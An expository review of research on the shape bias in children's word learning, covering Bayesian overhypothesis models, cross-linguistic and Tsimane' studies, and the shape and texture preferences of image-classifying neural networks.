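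In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) showed that an ideal learner could learn something about names in general from only eight objects. They start with an example of Goodman's, in which you empty several bags of marbles and find that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably guess that the rest are black too, because you have learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds a single colour.

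A hierarchical Bayesian model learns about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time. It describes the marbles drawn from bag *i* as follows:

α ~ Exponential(1)

β ~ Dirichlet(1)

θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

yᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from the distribution". yᵢ is the number of marbles of each colour that the learner has drawn from bag i, θᵢ is the true mix of colours in that bag, and β is the average mix across all the bags. The key quantity is α, which measures how mixed each bag tends to be. Almost every bag holds a single colour when α is small, and every bag resembles the overall average when α is large. The learner has to infer α from the bags it has seen.

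Kemp and colleagues compared this model with one in which α and β were fixed, so that it could learn only about individual bags. Both received the equivalent of ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, followed by one black marble from a new bag. The model that could learn about bags in general predicted that 99 per cent of the marbles in the new bag would be black. The other predicted 75 per cent, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained.

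For word learning, each name is a bag and each object is a marble, and the model has a separate α for shape, colour, texture and size. Kemp and colleagues gave it the features of the eight training objects from the 2002 study, with ten possible shapes, ten colours, ten textures and two sizes. The model inferred that things with the same name tend to share a shape. It favoured the shape match for both familiar and new names, and slightly more strongly for familiar ones, as the children did. The model can handle a shape it has never seen, but only by assuming that the learner already recognizes it as a shape.

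A simpler calculation shows why so few objects can be enough. Suppose there are ten equally likely shapes and only two hypotheses. Under "names go with shape", two objects with the same name always match. Under "no rule", the second object matches the first by chance, with a probability of 1/10. Four matching pairs therefore have these probabilities:

P(four matches | names go with shape) = 1

P(four matches | no rule) = (1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

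The evidence favours the rule by 10,000 to 1. Even a learner who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the rule would end with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour.

At odds of 100:1, a learner should expect another teema to have the same shape about 99 per cent of the time, but trained children chose the shape match on only 70 per cent of trials. Children forget, get distracted and sometimes prefer another toy. The rule in the calculation is also unrealistically strict, because a single pair of differently shaped objects with the same name would refute it. A more realistic rule would allow exceptions, and each match would then be slightly weaker evidence for it.

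The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a particular category happens to be defined by shape even though names in general are not. If this is true of one category in ten under "no rule", the probability that two objects with the same name match in shape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and four matching pairs favour the general rule by about 770 to 1. If all eight objects had been zups of the same shape, the evidence would favour the rule by only 10 to 1, because zups could be the exception. Two categories of four objects would give about 98 to 1. Eight categories of one object each would give no evidence, because no two objects would share a name.

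Kemp and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model. With a fixed number of examples, the best way to teach a general rule was to give two examples of as many categories as possible. They offered this as a new prediction to test with children. This pattern may help explain why the 2002 training worked so well with only two objects per name.

In the four-step account, Smith and colleagues describe children as learning about balls and cups first and about names in general afterwards, but in the Bayesian model the general rule can come first. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs contain one black and one white. The learner still knows little about any particular bag but can be fairly sure that bags in general are mixed. Similarly, a child who has seen one or two examples from each of many categories might have a general expectation about names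 while still being unsure what most of them cover.

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, the Bayesian model of Kemp and colleagues recovered a shape rule from artificial text, while small language models learned only the individual names from the same text. However, the test as described gave the language models no example of the new category to generalize from.

The no-name group is harder for the model to explain. Names matter in the model only because they indicate which objects belong together. The no-name children saw the same pairs as the children who learned the general rule, so they should have learned it too if they understood that each pair formed a category. Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood this. The children may have noticed only that shape stood out in those particular toys. If so, names helped by showing which objects were the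 same kind of thing. Alternatively, children may learn something specifically about words.

### Do children follow shape or look for kinds?

Two accounts of the shape bias differ on this question. Smith and her colleagues defend the attentional learning account, in which hearing an object name automatically draws a child's attention to shape because the child has so often heard the same name for objects of similar shape. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people trying to name the colour of the ink cannot help reading the word. Paul Bloom and others defend the shape-as-cue account, in which children take names to refer to kinds of things and use shape as evidence of an object's kind. If so, children should use shape whenever they think about kinds, even when no one has named anything, and should disregard it when they have better evidence.

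Diesendruck and Bloom found that children do use shape even when they hear no name and are simply asked for an object "of the same kind". In a further study, 32 three-year-olds heard a fact about an object instead of a name. Some heard a fact likely to be true of the whole kind, such as that the object was made in a particular factory. Others heard a fact true only of that object, such as "My uncle gave this to me." The children were then asked which other object the fact applied to. Out of four choices, they picked the object with the same shape an average of 2.7 times for facts about the kind and 2.0 times for facts about the individual object. Guessing would give an average of 1.33.

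The shape-as-cue account predicts a difference in this direction. But children also chose by shape more often than chance for facts about a single object, which Diesendruck and Bloom had not expected. They suggest that the question led children to think there must be a right answer, so the children fell back on shape as their most reliable strategy, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation afterwards.

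Children also stop relying on shape when they have a reason to. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts* (Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom, 2003), three-year-olds saw two objects of the same shape and heard why someone had made them alike even though they were meant to be different kinds of thing. The children then no longer showed a shape bias. *Word learning is 'smart'* (Booth and Waxman, 2002) describes a similar experiment in which four-year-olds watched someone take an unfamiliar object out of a box that fitted it exactly. The children extended the object's name to other objects but not to the box, although it had the same shape.

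Children's interest in kinds may also explain why experiments that set shape against function have given conflicting results. Diesendruck and Bloom describe one study in which the function was simple, such as wiping up water, and children followed shape. In another, the object could paint four parallel lines, and children followed function. Almost any absorbent object can wipe up water, but a tool that paints four parallel lines was almost certainly designed for that purpose, so its function is better evidence of what kind of thing it is.

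Booth and Waxman tested the attentional account more directly by keeping the objects the same and changing only what children believed about them. Twenty-four three-year-olds saw simple wooden objects with names like "dax". Half heard stories that made the objects sound like living things, for example that a dax had a mother and father who loved it. The other half heard, for example, that an astronaut had made the dax for a job on her spaceship. The experimenter then showed all the children other objects one at a time and asked whether each was another dax.

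Children who thought of the dax as a made object accepted 92 per cent of the objects that differed from it only in texture, while those who thought of it as a living thing accepted 65 per cent. Both groups accepted fewer than half of the objects that differed in shape. In a second experiment, the researchers glued plastic eyes to the objects, which in earlier work had led children to pay attention to texture as well as shape. Twelve children who heard the made-object stories still accepted 96 per cent of the texture changes, so the stories influenced them more than the eyes did.

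The statistical evidence for a difference between the two stories is weak. Each group had 12 children, and the difference was significant only because Booth and Waxman used a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The second experiment supports their interpretation, but it compared a new group of 12 children with a group from the first experiment.

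Smith, Jones and colleagues (2003), in *Whose DAM account?*, accepted the results but denied that the results counted against the attentional account. ("DAM" stands for "dumb attentional mechanism", a phrase from an earlier paper by Smith.) They had never claimed that children rely on perception alone. The stories were full of words that usually go with animals, and children could have learned to attend to texture when they hear such words, just as they learn to attend to shape when they hear a name. They also pointed out that the children's choices did not show whether attention shifted automatically or deliberately. They added that knowledge about kinds might itself consist of many learned associations, in which case the two sides would be describing the same thing at different levels.

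Smith and colleagues are right that a child's choice of object does not reveal how the child arrived at it. But if any informative story counts as a cue that children have learned to associate with a feature, it is hard to say what result would contradict the attentional account. Smith and colleagues themselves complain that researchers can treat the same finding as both a prediction of a theory and a refutation of it. They propose that both sides build detailed formal models.

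Part of the disagreement arises because the studies involved children of different ages. The training experiments were with children under 20 months and concern how the bias begins. The two-year-olds Diesendruck and Bloom tested averaged about two years and eight months, and most children have a shape bias by then. Diesendruck and Bloom state that they did not investigate its origin. A child could first learn from names that shape matters and later apply this to any question about kinds. Diesendruck and Bloom find it implausible that the bias for names and the bias for kinds have separate origins, but a single bias that begins with names and then spreads would avoid that objection.

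Why names helped in the 2002 experiment remains unsettled. Kemp and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could say "Look, they are both the same kind of thing" instead of using a name. Adding a group trained with this sentence to the original design would separate the two explanations. If these children extended new names by shape, names matter in training because they show which things belong together. If they chose at random, as the no-name group did, children trained with names must be learning something about words in particular. Each group would need many more than eight children, since a partial effect, somewhere between 32 and 65 per cent, would be easy to miss.

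## How the bias varies with language, culture and kind of object

If a few weeks of training can change which feature a child follows, years of growing up with a particular language and particular objects should be able to change it too. *The origins of the shape bias* (Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, 2022) compared English speakers in the United States with Tsimane' speakers in the Bolivian Amazon, who differ in both their language and the objects around them. The Tsimane' are an indigenous people who grow much of what they need and have less contact with markets than American families.

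The researchers reasoned that shape is a good guide to cups and toothbrushes, whose function determines their shape but not their colour or material, and a poorer guide to leaves, rocks and edible roots. They therefore expected children who mostly meet and talk about natural things to rely less on shape. The idea came from a day of piloting a naming task, when Tsimane' interpreters found the instructions straightforward but did not agree that the object of the same shape was necessarily the right answer.

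### American and Tsimane' choices

Each participant did one trial of the novel noun task. The example was an unfamiliar object, such as an arch of blue yarn. Of the three choices, one matched it in shape, one in material and one in colour. The researchers varied the example so that the same object was the shape match for one participant and the material match for another, which kept an eye-catching object from creating a bias by itself.

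| Participants | Number | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children | 30 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Tsimane' children | 37 | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| US adults | 144 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Tsimane' adults | 39 | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The children in both groups were five and a half years old on average. In a statistical model that combined children and adults, the odds of choosing shape were roughly three times as high for Americans as for the Tsimane'. The Tsimane' did not choose shape reliably more often than chance.

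To rule out guessing, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran two more experiments with Tsimane' children, in which one of the three choices was a distractor that differed from the example in shape, material and colour. If the children had been guessing, about 24 of the 72 would have picked the distractor, but only six did. Of the other 66, 22 chose the shape match and 44 chose the object that matched in material or colour. (The paper prints 20.57 per cent for shape in one of these experiments, but its figures add up to 100 only if that is a misprint for 28.57.) The researchers also gave 41 more adults a distractor as a fourth option, and one chose it.

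The Tsimane' were therefore following features of the example, but the children gave shape no special weight. The adults may have a weak shape bias, but the samples are too small to establish it. Across both adult experiments, 35 of 80 chose the shape match, more than chose any other object.

Two features of the method could have exaggerated the difference. First, the American adults took the test online and saw photographs, which may have made materials less noticeable. All the children, however, took the test in person with real objects. Second, the interpreters put the Tsimane' word for "one" before the new name to signal that the name referred to a whole object. But many Tsimane' speakers also accept number words with substances such as sand, so some participants may have taken the name to refer to the material.

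The test objects were also simple shapes made of yarn, foam and cloth, with no obvious use. The Tsimane' regularly use machetes, canoes and shotguns, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the Tsimane' might choose by shape more often if an object were clearly a tool.

### Objects, substances and animals

The same child uses different features to extend names for different kinds of thing. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, taught two-year-olds names for unfamiliar solid objects and unfamiliar non-solid substances. The children extended the objects' names to things of the same shape and the substances' names to things of the same material.

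The preference for material is weaker and appears later. *Attentional Biases in Artificial Noun Learning Tasks* (Samuelson, 2000) describes a test of 58 children aged 17 to 31 months. Even those with the largest vocabularies, who already had a shape bias for solid objects, showed no reliable preference when the example was a substance such as hair gel or face cream. The outcome also depends on the test. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* (Perry, Custode and colleagues, 2022) reports that children favoured material when the matching substance was also the same colour as the example, but that a later study found no such preference when only the material matched.

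Children have little practice with names for substances. By 30 months, they can say the names of an average of 197 solid objects but only 14 non-solid substances, 12 of which are food or drink.

When learning names for animals, children combine several features, which is why adding eyes to an object can make them attend to its texture as well as its shape. This fits real categories, since *Shifting ontological boundaries* (Yoshida and Smith, 2003) reports that adults judge animals of one kind to be alike in shape and texture, but artefacts of one kind to be alike mainly in shape.

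Children therefore learn something more elaborate than "names go with shape". Which features they expect to matter for a name depends on what kind of thing they think they are looking at, and cues such as solidity and eyes help them decide what kind it is.

### Japanese and Mandarin speakers

Some things fall between object and substance. A kidney-shaped lump of wax, for example, is solid and has an outline, but it is also just a piece of wax. *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning* (Imai and Gentner, 1997) used such things to compare English and Japanese, which treat nouns differently. English has count nouns, which take a plural and a number ("two cups"), and mass nouns, which do not ("some milk"). Japanese treats all nouns for inanimate things alike.

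Two-year-olds, two-and-a-half-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults learned new names for complex objects such as a wooden whisk, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and substances such as sand arranged in an S. They then chose between something with the same shape and something of the same material. The English sentences used "this dax" and "the dax", which could introduce either a count noun or a mass noun. *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology* (Imai and Mazuka, 2007) summarizes the results as follows.

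| Kind of thing | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Complex object | Shape | Shape |
| Simple object | Shape | Children: shape and material about equally; adults: material |
| Substance | No clear preference | Material |

Speakers of both languages distinguished complex objects from substances, so children do not need count and mass nouns to make that distinction. The two groups differed on the cases in between and on substances arranged in a striking shape.

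Imai and Mazuka tested whether the Japanese children were just following whatever stood out, without any idea of what kind of thing the name covered. They let 28 four-year-olds choose as many objects as they liked. A child guided by salience alone should often choose both the shape match and the material match. Children who had heard a name did so on only 4 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for those asked to find "the same thing". When there was a name, the children generally settled on one interpretation of it, even for the wax kidney.

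In Mandarin, which also lacks the distinction between count and mass nouns, the difference from English seems to grow with age. Subrahmanyam and Chen (2006), in *A crosslinguistic study of children's noun learning*, found that three-year-olds extended names by shape in both languages. English-speaking four-year-olds and adults did the same, while Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults extended them by material. Imai and Gentner had found differences between Japanese and American children at a much younger age, so the two studies differ on when a language begins to affect the choice.

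### What vocabulary, grammar and surroundings each predict

One possible cause is the make-up of early vocabulary. If children generalize from the nouns they already know, children with unusual vocabularies should have unusual preferences, and two languages whose first nouns are organized alike should produce the same bias. In support of the first prediction, Perry and colleagues report that children whose first words depart from the typical pattern attend to material or colour instead of shape. The second prediction is only partly right. Early Japanese nouns divide into shape-based names for solids and material-based names for non-solids, much as English ones do, which can explain why Japanese and American children agree about the whisk but not why they disagree about the wax kidney.

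Differences in how languages mark countable things could explain that disagreement. English speakers hear many more count nouns than mass nouns, so when they hear "the blicket" they can guess that it is a count noun and names a kind of object. Japanese grammar offers no such clue, so Japanese speakers have to judge by the thing's appearance. Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) defend this explanation in *Words as Windows to Thought*. It predicts that the two groups will differ most on ambiguous things, and that changing the grammar will change what people choose.

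Experiments have supported both predictions. Barner and colleagues describe a study in which half the bilingual participants did the naming task in English and half in Mandarin. Those tested in English chose by shape more often. Imai and Mazuka varied the grammar within English. Adults chose the shape match for simple objects 79 per cent of the time when they heard the new word as a count noun, but 15 per cent of the time when they heard it as a mass noun.

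Researchers disagree about whether grammar also changes how people see objects when no one names them. Barner and colleagues argue that it does not, because speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin gave the same ratings when asked to what extent unfamiliar things were objects. Imai and Mazuka's results suggest that it does in adults. When asked only to show "what's the same as this", American adults matched simple objects by shape 73 per cent of the time and Japanese adults 27 per cent. Four-year-olds in both language groups mostly chose at chance. Each group had only 14 or 15 people, and the adults may have named the objects silently, so the results may not reflect a difference in perception. If grammar does change perception, the effect develops well after the shape bias.

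Grammar is also unlikely to be the source of the shape bias itself. In *Linguistic Cues Enhance the Learning of Perceptual Cues*, Yoshida and Smith taught 36 Japanese two-year-olds names for two kinds of solid object and two kinds of non-solid substance over ten sessions. Some children always heard *hitotsu* ("one") with the solids and *sukoshi* ("a little") with the substances, a distinction similar to the one in English. The others heard the same sentence for both.

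In a test with new things and new names, all the groups extended the names of solids by shape on 72 to 85 per cent of trials, where chance was 33 per cent. The added words made a difference only for substances. When the test questions left these words out, children who had trained with them chose by material 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others. Training with the grammatical cue had strengthened the rule that substances are named by material, which children otherwise find hard to learn, and the effect lasted without the cue.

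Yoshida and Smith's earlier study also looked at the distinction between living and inanimate things, which Japanese grammar marks and English grammar does not. Japanese has one verb for "there is" with living things (*iru*) and another with inanimate things (*aru*). They predicted that Japanese children would be more likely to treat an ambiguous, faintly animal-like object as an animal, and would therefore require a match in texture as well as shape. Three experiments supported this. But a general Japanese leaning toward texture and material would produce the same result, and would also explain the choices with simple objects. The best evidence against this is that Japanese speakers still chose by shape for complex objects.

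The remaining possible explanation is exposure to manufactured objects. If it is right, people who speak the same language in different surroundings should choose differently, and people in similar surroundings should choose alike whatever language they speak. The Japanese results do not fit the second prediction. The children in Imai and Mazuka's study came from middle-class families in the suburbs of Tokyo and Chicago, so the Japanese children are unlikely to have seen too few factory-made objects.

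### Why the Tsimane' comparison cannot separate the causes

The exposure account predicts the Tsimane' result, but the two groups also differed in language and schooling, and the Americans were probably more used to answering odd questions from strangers. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues did not measure how many manufactured objects the children encountered or which nouns they knew. They list surroundings, the vocabulary of the language and habits of conversation as separate possible causes, and note that each affects the others. For example, people who live by farming and foraging need many words for plants, and children who hear those words learn categories that shape alone does not define.

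Comparing Tsimane' children from villages with more and fewer manufactured goods would hold language constant. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest a related study that would try to predict each child's shape bias from the child's vocabulary and the conversations in their community. The bilingual design would be harder to repeat, because few Tsimane' speak fluent Spanish and most of those who do live in town.

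### What the pooled evidence adds

The meta-analysis of 71 papers did not find a reliable difference between language groups. For solid objects, the average effect was 0.63 in Indo-European languages and 0.23 lower in other languages (p = 0.11). The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.51 to just above zero, so the data are consistent with no difference, but also with a bias that almost disappears outside Indo-European languages.

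The comparison was weak because 405 of the 486 effect sizes came from English. Japanese contributed 36, Mandarin 19 and Tsimane' three. With so few effect sizes from these languages, the researchers had to put all the non-Indo-European languages into one group, although Japanese and Tsimane' children have little else in common.

Averaging also hides Imai and Gentner's finding that speakers of the languages differed on simple objects but agreed on complex ones. Only five papers had classified their objects by complexity, too few for the meta-analysis to examine the two kinds separately. The pooled result is a good reason to doubt that speakers of East Asian languages have a much weaker shape bias in general. It provides little evidence for or against the narrower claim that language affects how people interpret ambiguous objects, and three effect sizes are too few to confirm or undermine the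 Tsimane' finding.

### A mixed origin

Tsimane' children understood the task but chose by shape no more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a strong, built-in preference for shape that works the same way in everyone. Such a preference also does not explain why bilinguals choose differently in their two languages. But learning does not have to start from nothing, because infants distinguish solid objects from substances when they have learned hardly any nouns and no grammar. Perry and colleagues describe experiments in which five-month-olds expected liquids and solids to move differently, and eight-month-olds kept track of how many objects went behind a screen but not how many piles of sand.

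The evidence best supports the view that children start with some ability to tell objects from substances and learn from experience which feature matters for naming each. For typical solid objects, they probably learn this mostly through vocabulary, and grammar influences which feature they choose when the object is ambiguous. The evidence that manufactured surroundings contribute comes from one study, whose test objects were simple shapes in craft materials, similar to the kind over which Japanese and English speakers also disagree. Testing Tsimane' children with whisks and lemon juicers would show whether they rely less on shape in general or only when nothing about an object suggests what it is for.

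## How neural networks come to prefer shape, colour or texture

Researchers can test how training affects a neural network's preference for shape, because they choose every image it learns from and can retrain it from scratch with one thing changed. They cannot alter a child's first two years in this way. Most of the networks in this research are image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture, pass them through layers of adjustable parameters, and output a probability for each category they have learned. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1,200 labelled photographs for each of 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog.

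### Shape against colour

A classifier cannot label a new object a dax, because its outputs cover only the categories it was trained on. Ritter and colleagues therefore used the last layer before the output, where the activity is a list of numbers that describes the picture. Pictures the network treats as alike produce similar lists. They showed a classifier called Inception an unfamiliar object, then one with the same shape in another colour and one with the same colour in another shape. They counted whichever of the two produced a list closer to the first object's as the network's choice.

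Inception chose the shape match 68 per cent of the time on photographs of objects from Linda Smith's laboratory and 97 per cent of the time on photographs from the web. In one of these sets, the object was a silver tuning fork and the choices were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo.

To test how much depended on chance, the researchers trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random initial parameters. On the laboratory photographs, the copies began with a slight preference for colour, choosing shape 45 per cent of the time on average. By the end of training they averaged 63 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. All the copies classified ImageNet photographs about equally well, and the small differences in accuracy did not predict which copies favoured shape most, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed how their preferences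 differed.

Ritter and colleagues call this variation large, but the test had only 50 sets of photographs, made by placing ten sets of objects on five backgrounds. A figure of 5 percentage points therefore amounts to two or three sets. The copies differed in how strongly they favoured shape, but none favoured colour.

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, asked how little experience a network needs to develop a shape bias. Children develop one with far fewer categories than ImageNet's 1,000. Feinman and Lake copied the design of the 2002 training study with toddlers. They trained networks on categories defined by shape, then tested them with shapes, colours and textures that had not appeared in training.

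The first network received objects as strings of ones and zeros, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. Before training, it chose shape, colour and texture matches about equally often. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it chose the shape match for new objects 80 per cent of the time. A second network, which received pictures of coloured polygons, needed more training because it had to extract shape from pixels, and reached 75 per cent with six examples of each of eight categories. Both networks could extend familiar categories to new members before they could apply the shape rule to new categories, the order Smith and colleagues proposed for children.

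These figures are a poor guide to whether the networks learned almost as quickly as toddlers. The first network went through its 12 objects 200 times, and the second went through its 48 pictures 400 times. The toddlers learned from two examples of each of four categories, but they had already spent 17 months looking at other things. Unlike the children's test, Feinman and Lake's involved no new name and measured which pictures the network treated as similar. The trained toddlers used shape to extend names, whereas these networks had come to treat shape as the main way in which objects resemble each other.

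When Feinman and Lake labelled the polygons by colour instead, the network developed a colour bias faster than it had developed a shape bias. The bias reached 73 per cent with just three examples of each of two categories. A network can recognize a colour from a single pixel, but it has to combine many pixels to recognize a shape.

### Shape against texture

A year after Ritter's study, networks trained on the same photographs seemed to have the opposite bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. The researchers used style transfer to repaint one photograph with the surface pattern of another, producing, for example, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

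They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four networks. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of the people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent matched the shape. The figure was 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 31 per cent for GoogLeNet, which belongs to the same Inception family as the network in Ritter's study.

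The two results are compatible because one test compared shape with colour and the other compared shape with texture. Colour is of little help in classifying ImageNet photographs, since cars and dogs come in many colours. Texture is much more useful, because nearly all elephants have skin with a similar texture. A network can therefore rely on texture more than shape and on shape more than colour, and a test of only two of these features will show only part of that ranking.

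Geirhos and colleagues showed that neural networks can often classify photographs from texture alone. They trained versions of ResNet-50 that could combine information only within small patches of the picture, and so could not use an object's overall shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the right category was among the network's top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for the full network.

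They then made a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the small-patch network's score fell to 10 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81 per cent of the time in the cue-conflict test, up from 22 per cent when trained on the original photographs. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training images.

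### How the test picture affects the result

In the repainted pictures, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, whereas in a child's novel noun task the texture stops at the edge of the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background of the same pictures to white in steps and tested several networks at each step. They used sets of three pictures, as Ritter and colleagues had, and recorded which of the two matches the network treated as more similar to the first picture.

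ResNet-50 chose shape only 2 per cent of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white background. Several other networks reached 70 to 80 per cent, including one trained without labels on video from a camera that a single child wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A ResNet-50 trained without labels using the DINO method reached nearly 100 per cent.

Tartaglini and colleagues had changed both the background and the way of measuring a choice. To separate the two effects, they repeated the experiment using the networks' ordinary category outputs, as in the original study, for the networks that had them. The results were very similar, so the background made the difference.

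A network can score high for shape without having learned anything. An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape when the objects were in the same position in each picture, perhaps because two identical outlines in the same place share many pixels. Feinman and Lake had the same problem and avoided it by giving texture its own input channel, separate from colour.

The last experiment was the closest to the test used with children. It used 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 textures, with the objects placed at random positions on a white background. The untrained ResNet-50 now chose at chance, so any preference in the trained networks had to come from training. Several networks chose shape more often than their untrained versions, but the preference was weaker than with familiar categories, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large.

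People chose shape even in the original pictures with textured backgrounds, so a difference between people and networks remains. Part of this difference could come from the icons people clicked to answer, which showed the objects' shapes and may have encouraged people to choose by shape. The networks may also have had trouble separating an object from its background.

### Labels, cropping and architecture

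In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether CNNs find shape hard to learn. They used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, and trained one set of networks to name the shape and another to name the texture. One set of pictures showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" differed only in scale. Networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones.

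This shows that CNNs can learn shape, but it doesn't rule out a preference for one feature over the other. In each task only one of the two features predicted the right answer, and a preference matters most when both do.

Random cropping is one cause of the texture bias. Engineers usually train classifiers on random crops, which may contain as little as 8 per cent of the original photograph. A small crop of a dog still shows fur but may show only part of the outline, so shape becomes a less reliable guide to the label. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. The three other networks they tested also shifted toward shape.

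Other changes made texture less reliable. The table shows the results as the researchers added one change after another to ResNet-50's training. Accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess was right.

| Training | Shape choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
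| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network favoured shape even though its training included no repainted photographs. It recognized 30.5 per cent of human-drawn sketches, compared with 22.4 per cent for the standard network. But it was 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful clue that it used less.

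The training labels also affect which features a network prefers. A network that must tell apart dozens of dog breeds with similar outlines has to rely on differences in their coats. To test the effect of the task, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs to work out how far each picture had been rotated. Texture often looks the same whichever way up it is, so it helps little with this task. The share of shape choices rose from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent in one architecture and from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent in another. Feinman and Lake's experiments show the role of labels more directly, since labelling the same kind of polygon by shape or by colour produced opposite biases.

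Architecture made less difference. One network replaced the usual scanning filters with attention, which weighs parts of the picture according to their content. It chose shape 20 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for a matched CNN. Networks designed to resemble the primate visual system chose shape no more often than others. But Tartaglini and colleagues found large differences between networks on identical pictures, so architecture and training method together can still matter a great deal.

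A network with a strong texture bias may still contain plenty of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape from the internal activity of AlexNet, an early CNN, as it processed repainted pictures. The classifier identified the right shape out of 16 in 78 per cent of cases and the right texture in 66 per cent. But AlexNet's own answers followed texture more often than shape, and its final layers made little use of the shape information.

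### Salience against predictiveness

Cropping, distortion and labels affect how well a feature predicts the right answer, so they cannot explain a preference between features that predict it equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created this situation in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Their training pictures showed simple figures on a black background, and each label went with one colour, one shape, one size and one orientation. For example, every picture with the first label might show a small red triangle at the same angle. A network could get every answer right by using any one of the four features.

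The researchers then tested the networks on mixed pictures, such as a figure with the colour of one category and the shape of another. Three very different architectures all favoured colour. Two followed it almost perfectly, and their answers matched shape only a third of the time, as expected by chance with three labels. The third architecture, a small ResNet, also made some use of the other features. When the researchers removed colour from the useful features, the networks mainly followed size.

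The order of preference hardly changed across ten random initializations. These networks' prior odds in favour of colour were far higher than the 3:1 in the earlier example.

Scimeca and colleagues traced networks' preference for colour over shape to the number of parameter settings that solve the task. With some settings a network classifies by colour, and with others by shape, and training stops at any setting that fits the data. They found that colour solutions take up far more of the space of possible settings, so training is much more likely to reach one. They attribute this to simplicity, because a rule about colour has a shorter description than a rule about shape, and earlier theoretical work had shown that settings that compute simple functions vastly outnumber those that compute complex ones. They also found shape solutions by training on pictures in which only shape predicted the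 label.

This result seems to contradict Ritter's finding that networks prefer shape to colour. The results probably differ because colour, which networks pick up easily, predicted the label perfectly in this experiment but poorly in ImageNet, the dataset behind Ritter's finding.

How much salience can compensate for poor prediction is a question that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, answered with artificial data. (They call salience "availability".) Each example has two hidden features, z₁ and z₂, and one of two labels. The predictiveness of a feature is the probability that its sign, positive or negative, matches the label. The network does not see the features directly. It receives a longer list of numbers,

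x = a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Raising a₁ makes the first feature more salient without changing how well it predicts the label.

When both features predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the salient one. They could still rely more on the salient feature when it was less predictive than the other, if it was salient enough. The researchers compared each network with a statistically ideal classifier, which also makes some use of the less predictive feature, so they counted only reliance beyond what the data justified as bias. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while networks without any nonlinear step between their layers had little bias.

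The same paper derives a rule for when salience wins, using a mathematical approximation for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The researchers asked how much the network's predictions would change if they adjusted the salience of each feature slightly. For a purely linear network, both features have the same effect. For a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, the difference between the two effects has the same sign as

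(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)²

where μ increases with a feature's predictiveness. The network therefore leans toward the feature with the larger product of salience and predictiveness.

Suppose one feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, giving μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04. The network prefers the less reliable feature if it is more than about 1.24 times as salient. If both are equally reliable, it prefers the more salient one. The rule gives only the direction of the preference, and the effect in this approximation is extremely faint, appearing only in the ninth derivative, so the experiments are better evidence that the bias can be large.

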